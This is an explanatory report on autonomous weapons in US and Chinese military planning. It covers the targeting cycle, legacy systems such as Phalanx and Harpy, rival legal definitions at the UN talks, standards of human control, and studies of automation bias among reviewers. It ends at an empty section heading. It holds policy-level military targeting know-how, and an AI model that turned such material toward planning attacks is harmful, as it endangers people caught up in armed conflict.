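# Autonomous Weapons and AI in American and Chinese Military Planning

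## How a target is attacked, and the US-China military setting

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The United States and China are both reorganising their forces around uncrewed vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI), and each is preparing for a war with the other over Taiwan. Suppose that war has begun and a drone is patrolling the Taiwan Strait, between the island and the Chinese mainland. Its sensors detect a ship. Seconds later its radio link goes dead, perhaps because the enemy is jamming it. The ship could be a destroyer, a ferry or a freighter, and nobody at headquarters can see it any more.

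Who or what decides next depends on choices people made before take-off. If an operator has to approve each attack, the drone can only circle or fly home. If the operator picked out this ship before the mission, a homing weapon can finish the attack alone. If engineers have loaded a description of enemy warships and a commander has released the drone to attack whatever matches it, software chooses the target. In that last case a person still made a decision, but it was about a class of ships, and they made it hours earlier without having seen this one.

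In 2012, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) set a rule for armed drones that lose contact with their operators. The rule appeared in the first edition of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has selected. Such weapons on drones had to be designed so that, if the link was lost or degraded, they would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already chosen. The department's revised *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits this wording, but its new definitions have much the same effect, since a weapon that picked its own target after losing contact would no longer count as semi-autonomous. A weapon that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous may continue without the link,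 within the time and area its commander intended.

### The six steps of an attack

American forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain, or more neutrally, the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) is the manual for all the services, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* is a plainer version. Many targets come from a list, and detailed planning for a day of air operations generally starts 72 hours ahead, so commanders mostly use the six steps to confirm what they have already decided. They have to do all the work on the spot when a target is unplanned, like the ship in the strait.

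1. Find. A sensor picks up something that might be a target. Commanders have set out beforehand where to look and what matters most. If the object remains unclear, the search continues.
2. Fix. Operators turn further sensors on the object to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They may identify it by sight, by its electronic emissions or by an identification friend-or-foe system, and they estimate how long it will stay open to attack.
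3. Track. Sensors follow the object without a break. If they lose it, operators will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.
4. Target. Someone decides whether to attack, and with what. Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when force is allowed) and a list of places that forces may not strike. They also estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six.
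5. Engage. The order goes to the crew or operator of the weapon, who must receive it and understand it. Checks on the target's identity continue throughout the attack.
6. Assess. Sensors examine the result. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack.

In the Taiwan case, the link fails between find and fix. The drone has detected a ship, but no person has confirmed what the ship is or approved an attack, and no order can get through. Air Force doctrine delegates the authority to engage to the command post that has the best information and direct communications with the weapon's operators. Under jamming, the best information is on board the drone, but the people with the authority to engage cannot reach it. Autonomy is one way around this problem because it lets a commander make the targeting decision in general terms before launch.

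The need for speed can shorten the targeting cycle even when the link holds. When the aircraft that detects a target also carries a weapon, the U.S. Air Force expects the find and fix steps to happen almost together and the later approvals to go through without long coordination. According to its doctrine, compressing the decision increases risk because it leaves less time to coordinate.

Software already does a good deal of this work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe find, fix, track and assess as relying heavily on sensors, and target and engage as heavy on labour and decisions. Automation has gone furthest in the sensor-heavy steps, but it extends to the others. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in,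 as long as the operator selects the target. So software could label the shape in the strait as a destroyer, alert the operator and choose when to fire, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous if a person picked the ship.

There is much less public evidence about Chinese practice. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), probably already used basic AI to help sift sensor data. He also cited an April 2023 news report of a PLA test in which AI helped to aim artillery. The first claim is an analyst's inference, and Stokes warned that secrecy surrounds the whole field.

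### Phalanx and Harpy

Weapons that run most or all of the cycle by themselves are older than modern AI. The US Navy developed Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, to shoot down anti-ship missiles that get through a fleet's outer defences, when a crew has very little time to respond. According to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun went through operational tests at sea in 1977. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact sheet, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions that Phalanx performs autonomously. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, and its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing. The crew decides whether to switch it to automatic and whether to stop it.

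Harpy applies the same idea away from ships. It is a loitering munition, an expendable drone that waits over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) dates its unveiling to the early 1990s. It targets the radars of air-defence batteries, which it detects by the signals they emit. Its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in a sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and claims that it searches for, identifies and attacks radars. IAI also says that a force can launch it without knowing where the target is. These are a seller's claims, but the functions they describe match the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to Wikipedia's *IAI Harpy*, Israel sold the munition to China in 1994 for around $55 million. Ten years later, after China had sent its Harpies back to Israel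 for an upgrade, they became the focus of an American effort to restrict arms transfers to Beijing. China's purchase came two decades before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

Both designs rely on a narrowly defined target. Phalanx shoots at fast objects close to the ship it protects, with a crew on hand. Harpy looks for a kind of radio emission that few civilian objects produce. A ship in crowded waters is harder to classify, and AI that recognises objects in images widens the range of things a weapon can try to attack. AI may also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, as the Turkish news channel Anews noted in an explainer on the UN talks. Older designs have this problem to a lesser degree.

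### Why Taiwan, and who gives the orders

Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Washington sells the island arms and leaves open whether American forces would fight for it. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, described the options the PLA is refining against Taiwan. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks* lists them as an amphibious invasion, large-scale firepower strikes and possibly a blockade. In 2024 the PLA tested parts of these options in exercises whose objectives included US forces in the Pacific.

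Stokes described a Chinese concept, "multidomain precision warfare", based on the observation that American forces' networks give them power but also make them dependent on one another. Chinese planners would attack the connections, including satellite and other electromagnetic communications, before trying to sink ships one by one. If the drone in the strait is American, the loss of its radio link is roughly the result they would want.

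The PLA has three target dates for its modernization. Xi Jinping, China's leader, publicly set the nearest one, 2027, in October 2020. It marks a hundred years since the PLA's founding, and The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* gives its official name as the "centennial military building goal". By then the PLA is to speed up three kinds of modernization at once. Stokes explains that mechanization means modern equipment, informatization means networks that connect it, and intelligentization means bringing in AI and other new technologies. The PLA is to have "basically" completed its modernization by 2035 and to be a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. The think tank Beyond the Horizon compared six successive Pentagon reports and found the mid-century goal in all of them, while 2027 was a newer milestone.

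The 2027 date attracts the most attention and is the most loosely interpreted. The Pentagon concluded, in a passage that Israel National News quoted at length, that Beijing expects by the end of 2027 to have forces that could "fight and win" a war over Taiwan. This is an American assessment of the capability the PLA intends to have. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported that Xi has directed the PLA to be ready to win if he orders it to fight. The date is therefore a deadline for readiness, and is weak evidence of when, or whether, China will attack. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) found that extensive purges had disrupted the PLA's leadership while its capabilities continued to advance.

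Xi commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and the force answers to the Communist Party. The US president is commander-in-chief, and orders go through the secretary of defense to the regional commands, including Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii, which covers Taiwan. In October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the US military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

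Yet both systems also reserve important decisions for senior leaders. American commanders must refer a strike to the secretary of defense or the president when the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold. Stokes expects Chinese leaders, who insist on tight political control, to hesitate before giving AI a role in strategic decisions. Autonomous weapons fit poorly with this practice because they move decisions down to the front line.

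### The law of war and the weapons convention

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and three of its rules apply directly to the drone. Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property and to aim only at the former, so the drone may target the destroyer but not the ferry. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack on the destroyer may therefore be lawful in open water but unlawful when a crowded ferry is alongside. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and moment, and calling off the attack if the facts change. Losing the link to the drone interferes most with this last rule, because a person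 can no longer call off the attack.

Distinction depends heavily on the fix step, where better sensors and software may help. Proportionality is judged in the target step and is harder to turn into a calculation. American staffs estimate casualties by a repeatable method, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding proportionality by "a mechanistic or numeric process" alone. A commander has to weigh the expected casualties against what the attack would achieve, and the value of sinking a ship can change within an hour.

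Governments are discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's restrictions are in its protocols, each of which covers one class of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and binds only the states that accept it. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) began in 2014 and moved to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). States still have not agreed on a definition of LAWS.

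The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. The United States and China can therefore each block a new protocol, or even a mandate to negotiate one. Any text that does pass has the acquiescence of the major military powers taking part, which is the usual argument for tolerating the delay. In November 2026 the parties extended the experts' work through 2028 without deciding whether its result will be legally binding.

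The drone over the strait raises three questions that can't be answered from the manuals or the treaty. First, how are the two militaries changing their plans, and how much of the targeting cycle do they intend to give to software? Second, what has each government said about the role a person must play in an attack? Third, how does competition between them affect restraint, meaning a state's willingness not to build a weapon, not to use it, or to use it only under limits?

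## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Suppose a drone over the Taiwan Strait loses its communications link, finds a ship that matches its stored description of an enemy destroyer, and attacks. It is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, the Red Cross's, and the one in the latest UN text, but not under the definition China gave the UN talks in 2018. Two governments could therefore make the same promise about "lethal autonomous weapons" and mean quite different machines.

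### The three American classes

The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To select means to identify an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subclass designed to let operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

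The Congressional Research Service uses the popular phrases "human out of the loop" for autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "in the loop" for semi-autonomous ones. The glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous, though these phrases can suggest otherwise. Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even while a sailor stands ready to switch it off. The definition does not depend on AI or lethality. A radar-guided gun from 1980 meets it as fully as a drone running a neural network, and the Pentagon applies the directive to non-lethal force as well.

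Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on the phrase "specific target group". The Pentagon uses it to mean a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. If an operator selects a flotilla of six ships and lets the software rank them and time the shots, the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the operator tells the same weapon to attack any destroyer of a given model, it counts as autonomous, even if only two such destroyers are at sea, because the operator has not selected particular ships.

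The Pentagon's definition has a separate clause for "fire and forget" homing missiles because they find their targets after launch without further help from the crew. It counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only targets the operator selected. A missile fired across empty water at one known ship meets that test, but the same missile fired into a shipping lane with no particular ship selected does not.

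The two main definitions are also mismatched. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that people *intend* to use only on targets they have selected. A drone that can select targets, but whose owner makes it wait for approval, fits both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each attack. The directive partly resolves this by treating any weapon with both modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior approval. It is less clear about a drone that has no official autonomous mode but would have one if somebody deleted the approval prompt, although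 deleting it should count as a modification that needs its own approval.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and any system that is not a weapon system. Mines are the strangest exclusion, since no operator is present to choose a mine's victim. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters more for the future, because it may mean that the directive does not cover targeting software.

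### The Red Cross and UN definitions

In a May 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defined autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates or launches the weapon, which then strikes on its own when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a tank. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and does not know what it will be or exactly when or where the strike will happen.

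The core of the ICRC's definition is nearly the same as that of the American one, but the ICRC does not exclude mines and describes the problem as the user's lack of knowledge. Campaigners use similar terms. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations describe weapons that select and engage targets through sensor processing instead of human input.

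The ICRC does not propose to ban every weapon that meets its definition. If it did, governments might have reason to reject a definition wide enough to include air-defence guns that navies have used for decades. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, which would include warships and tanks. It has also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Phalanx, which shoots at missiles and aircraft, could stay in service under such rules.

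The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent years on its own wording. During 2025, the chair's draft described a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that "can select and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Whether to add the word "identify" was one of the most debated issues of the week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* includes the word, describing a "functionally integrated combination" that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

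A weapon must perform every function on that list to fall within the class, so adding "identify" can only narrow it. A state could argue that a weapon falls outside the class because a person or another system identified the target. The effect may be small, though, because selection already means identification in the Pentagon's glossary, and it is hard to see how a weapon could select a target that it had not in some sense identified.

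The experts were still arguing over paragraph 25 when their final session opened on 31 August 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a paper of the chair's suggestions on that paragraph alone, dated the same day. Later that week the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the paragraph, according to an automatic UN transcript. He said the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Giving a system a class of targets to search for does not exclude it from the characterization. This differs from a case where the people planning an attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation.

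This is very close to the American "specific target group", and it also gives a formation as an example. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had told the same session that adding "specific" might make the paragraph more precise. The American and UN texts still differ over capability. On the chair's reading, if the Altius drone can attack without approval, it would not matter that Anduril's customers make it wait for approval.

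The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September, with 128 countries in agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The newspaper described the text as "defining" LAWS, which slightly overstates its status, because no state has accepted paragraph 25 as a legal definition. In den Bosch called the paragraph a working characterization, and Turkey put on record that it is descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings.

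### China's five characteristics

China submitted a working paper to the UN talks in April 2018 that gave LAWS five basic characteristics:

1. Lethality. The weapon has enough payload, and the means, to kill.
2. Autonomy. No human intervenes in or controls the weapon at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination. Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
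5. Evolution. It learns by interacting with its environment, and its functions grow in ways that exceed human expectations.

China wrote that LAWS should "include but not be limited to" these five characteristics. The only workable reading is that a weapon must have all five at once, because if one were enough, a rifle would count as a LAWS simply for being lethal. On this reading, "not be limited to" allows more conditions to be added.

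A weapon must have all five characteristics to count as a LAWS. Very few weapons, if any, would qualify, because some of the characteristics are defects. No commander gains from being unable to call off an attack when a ceasefire begins or friendly ships enter the area. A weapon that attacks regardless of target would be wasted on decoys and fishing boats or hit its own side, and the rule of distinction already forbids its use. If a weapon keeps changing in unexpected ways, prewar tests are of little use in predicting what it will do during the war. A state might accept one of these defects to gain something else, and under jamming it may accept a weapon that it can't recall, but it is very hard to think of a reason to want all of them.

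The definition is also easy to escape, because a manufacturer has to remove only one characteristic. A drone could hunt people, make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, and be impossible to stop after launch. If its software cannot change after it leaves the factory, it does not evolve and is therefore not a LAWS.

In a second working paper in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have the same five characteristics. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control, which means that people can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

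China's two categories leave a wide gap between them. The jammed drone over the strait does not qualify as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, or as unacceptable, because it attacks only what looks like a destroyer and learns nothing on the way. Many of the weapons that a military would want for a war under heavy jamming also fall into this gap, leaving unclear how they should be treated.

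China did not block the GGE's report in September 2026, although paragraph 25 defines autonomous weapons by capability, and a weapon can qualify without being unstoppable, indiscriminate or self-evolving. This is weak evidence that China has changed its position, since the paragraph leaves every state free to argue for another definition later.

### Six hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same six cases. The classifications are inferences from the wording, and no government has endorsed them as a set. The GGE column follows the December 2025 draft and the chair's explanation of the final paragraph.

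| Case | Pentagon | Red Cross | GGE | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, with its crew watching | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not a LAWS; acceptable while the crew can stop it |
| Harpy, launched to search for radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not a LAWS, because it attacks only radars; acceptable only if people can suspend it |
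| Homing mine that releases a torpedo at a passing submarine | Outside the directive, which excludes mines | Autonomous | Autonomous, if recognising a submarine's sound counts as identifying it | Not a LAWS; in the gap if nobody can switch it off |
| Drone that locks on in the last seconds to a target a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless it is capable of choosing another target | Not a LAWS, because a person chose the target |
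| Swarm given an area and a type of vehicle to attack | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not a LAWS if it attacks only that type; acceptable only if people can suspend it |
| Targeting software whose recommendations a person approves | Not a weapon system in itself | Not autonomous | Not autonomous while a person selects | Not a LAWS |

China's 2018 definition covers none of the six examples. The other three definitions agree on Phalanx, Harpy and the swarm. This suggests that, China's text aside, the dispute over definitions is narrower than a decade of talks would imply. The three differ on mines and on how to treat things a weapon could do but has not yet done.

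Drones that lock on late are the most common of these weapons in current wars and the easiest to misclassify. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones' AI could adjust their flight after losing the signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. Under the Pentagon's definition, the drones would be semi-autonomous because people chose the targets. Under the GGE's capability test, their classification depends on whether a drone could have found another aircraft on its own if the chosen one had moved, which only someone with access to the software could determine.

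Facts like these are usually in dispute. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. Ukrainian intelligence claims that the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, selects and attacks targets on its own. A clearer definition would not settle either case without the software or the mission records.

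### Proposals to revise the American definitions

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Analysts took this as an opportunity to argue about the definitions.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want a wider definition. Their CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* (2026) starts from the fact that the American test is functional, meaning it depends on who selects the target rather than what the machine is made of. In practice, though, people apply the test to the drone or missile that delivers the explosion. Software now combines sensor feeds and assigns tasks to drones, and it could eventually decide what to strike and when. A drone that flies to whatever coordinates it receives doesn't select a target,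 so officials who inspected the drones one by one could conclude that none was autonomous, even if no person had chosen any of the targets.

Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Their evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single attack by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people, and Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to run such a force with fewer people.

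The Pentagon's plans give the argument some support. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, described a revision of American targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is accurate, current targeting software belongs in the last row of the table. But if software under the revised doctrine initiated an attack while a person only watched, it would be acting as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

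The main objection to the CSIS proposal is that its scope is unclear. The definition covers only agents that select and engage targets without a person, so it would leave out today's software, whose recommendations a person approves. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that sorts reconnaissance photographs or sends ammunition to the front, and officials who had to treat all of these as weapons would have less time for the dangerous ones. The change may also be partly unnecessary. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which includes a weapon's related equipment. A lawyer could argue that this already covers software that commands a missile, though CSIS's proposal would make that explicit.

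In a July 2026 Just Security article, Tan argued for a smaller change, which would keep the three classes but have the Pentagon explain how they apply to difficult targets and new kinds of AI. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds the directive unclear on whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and on whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

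The glossary is stricter than Tan acknowledges, because its definition of a specific target group excludes general classes of targets, so "any armored vehicle" cannot qualify. Unless the drones can recognise the individual tanks that the brigade saw, they are now searching an area for a type of vehicle, which is the fifth case in the table. On that reading, the swarm became an autonomous weapon when the formation broke up, and the brigade should have either had it approved as one or made it request new instructions.

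The glossary has no measure of how long a group stays the same group, which is a practical problem for Tan's proposal. A flotilla in open water may still be recognisable after several hours, while a tank platoon can disappear into a wood in minutes. A single limit on time or distance would be too strict for the flotilla and too loose for the platoon. Separate limits for each kind of target would be more sensible, but the Pentagon would have to keep rewriting them as sensors improved, and an enemy who learned them would know how long its tanks had to stay scattered.

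## What human control over a strike requires

Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under any of the main definitions, as long as a person approves each recommendation. That approval can follow an hour spent comparing fresh satellite images with other intelligence, or it can be a click after reading one line on a screen. Governments and campaigners use four phrases to describe what they expect of this person, and the requirements differ greatly.

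### Four standards

A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches a system that attacks unless they stop it. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", under which a person understands each use of force, can limit it and answers for it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation. No treaty defines these phrases, so the definitions here are a reading of common usage.

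| Standard | What the person must know | What they must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | That the system proposes this attack | Approve or refuse it | Just before each attack |
| On the loop | That an attack is starting or under way | Stop it in time | During the attack |
| Meaningful human control | How the weapon behaves, what it will hit and what is nearby | Limit targets, area and duration; call off the attack; answer for the result | At design, at launch and, where possible, at the moment of attack |
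| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Enough for this weapon in this situation | Exercise judgment over the use of force, in a form that varies | Often at design and launch; at the moment of attack only if the case requires it |

The two loop phrases describe a person's place in a sequence, not how much the person knows. Someone can be in the loop and know almost nothing about the target. But a captain who switches Phalanx to automatic in empty water, knowing which aircraft are nearby, has made a well-informed decision, even though no sailor could judge each incoming missile in the seconds available.

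The best argument for the American standard is that it allows people to exercise their judgment early, when they have time. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has made a version of this argument, according to the Associated Press. He can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided people are confident it will be violent only where they intend. The standard's weakness is that it calls for "appropriate" human judgment without setting a minimum. Bloomberg News judged that the wording falls far short of what campaigners for meaningful human control want, and the revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates an action while a person monitors it. But "meaningful" has no agreed measure either, and an army could describe a ten-second review as meaningful control.

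### How long a reviewer has

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. If ten people had divided the review of those targets among themselves and worked all 24 hours without a break, they could have spent at most 14.4 minutes on each target. If each had worked eight hours, they could have spent at most 4.8 minutes per target.

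| Targets a day | Ten reviewers, no rest | Ten reviewers, eight-hour shifts | Reviewers needed to spend an hour on each target, eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 43 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 125 |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds | 1,250 |

The top row is the campaign average, based on the figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days from The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. It fits a CSIS estimate, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

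These figures are illustrations, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or for how long. Planners had also prepared part of the first day's list before the war, when they had more time. Still, the bottom row is more realistic than it looks. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) describes an ambition of "a thousand decisions", which means sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. Ten reviewers splitting the work would have 36 seconds for each object.

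Militaries buy this software partly to need fewer people, which conflicts with the obvious remedy of hiring more reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Pentagon's Maven system, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not checking targets, so the comparison exaggerates the loss of scrutiny. Still, some of the staff cut from such a cell might have noticed a problem.

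Giving reviewers plenty of time doesn't guarantee that they will check the recommendations carefully. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so that each of the ten reviewers sees about one bad target in a hundred. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right about 99% of the time, and their record will look almost the same as a careful colleague's, except that they work faster. Their commander will discover the difference only if someone investigates the strikes afterwards.

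A reviewer who clicks to approve a strike controls it only if they have information that does not come from the recommendation itself, enough time to use that information, and the authority to refuse without having to prove that the machine is wrong. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI identifies and recommends the targets.

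### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people discard good advice because it came from a machine. Both errors have led to deaths in military operations.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that track aircraft and distinguish friendly ones from enemy missiles. Each accident began with an error in an automated aid, and the Army's habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. The crews were supposed to catch such errors, but their training and procedures encouraged them to defer to the machine.

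In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule requiring a person to make the decision would not have prevented this accident or the Patriot accidents.

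Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

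Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a modest amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge is riskier than none. People who had done well during practice also switched less. The main measure is rough because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

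Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

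This is encouraging, since the cadets had more training and made fewer than half as many errors of this kind. But they were students answering a 12-minute survey, and no lives were at stake. They also switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers treat this as well-calibrated trust, though the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who believes a test report that overstates a system's reliability could likewise trust bad advice.

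In the study, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence that aversion is the bigger problem.

The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total for the cadets, 516, is close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, which is about 519 (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% with an AI adviser). If they counted all of those trials, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

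Evidence from outside the military supports the same conclusion about training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. All four that found none had experts do realistic tasks, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make its consequences worse.

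Better software may not help as much as one would hope. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore check a targeting system less carefully when it is nearly always right.

### Maven and commercial AI in the Iran war

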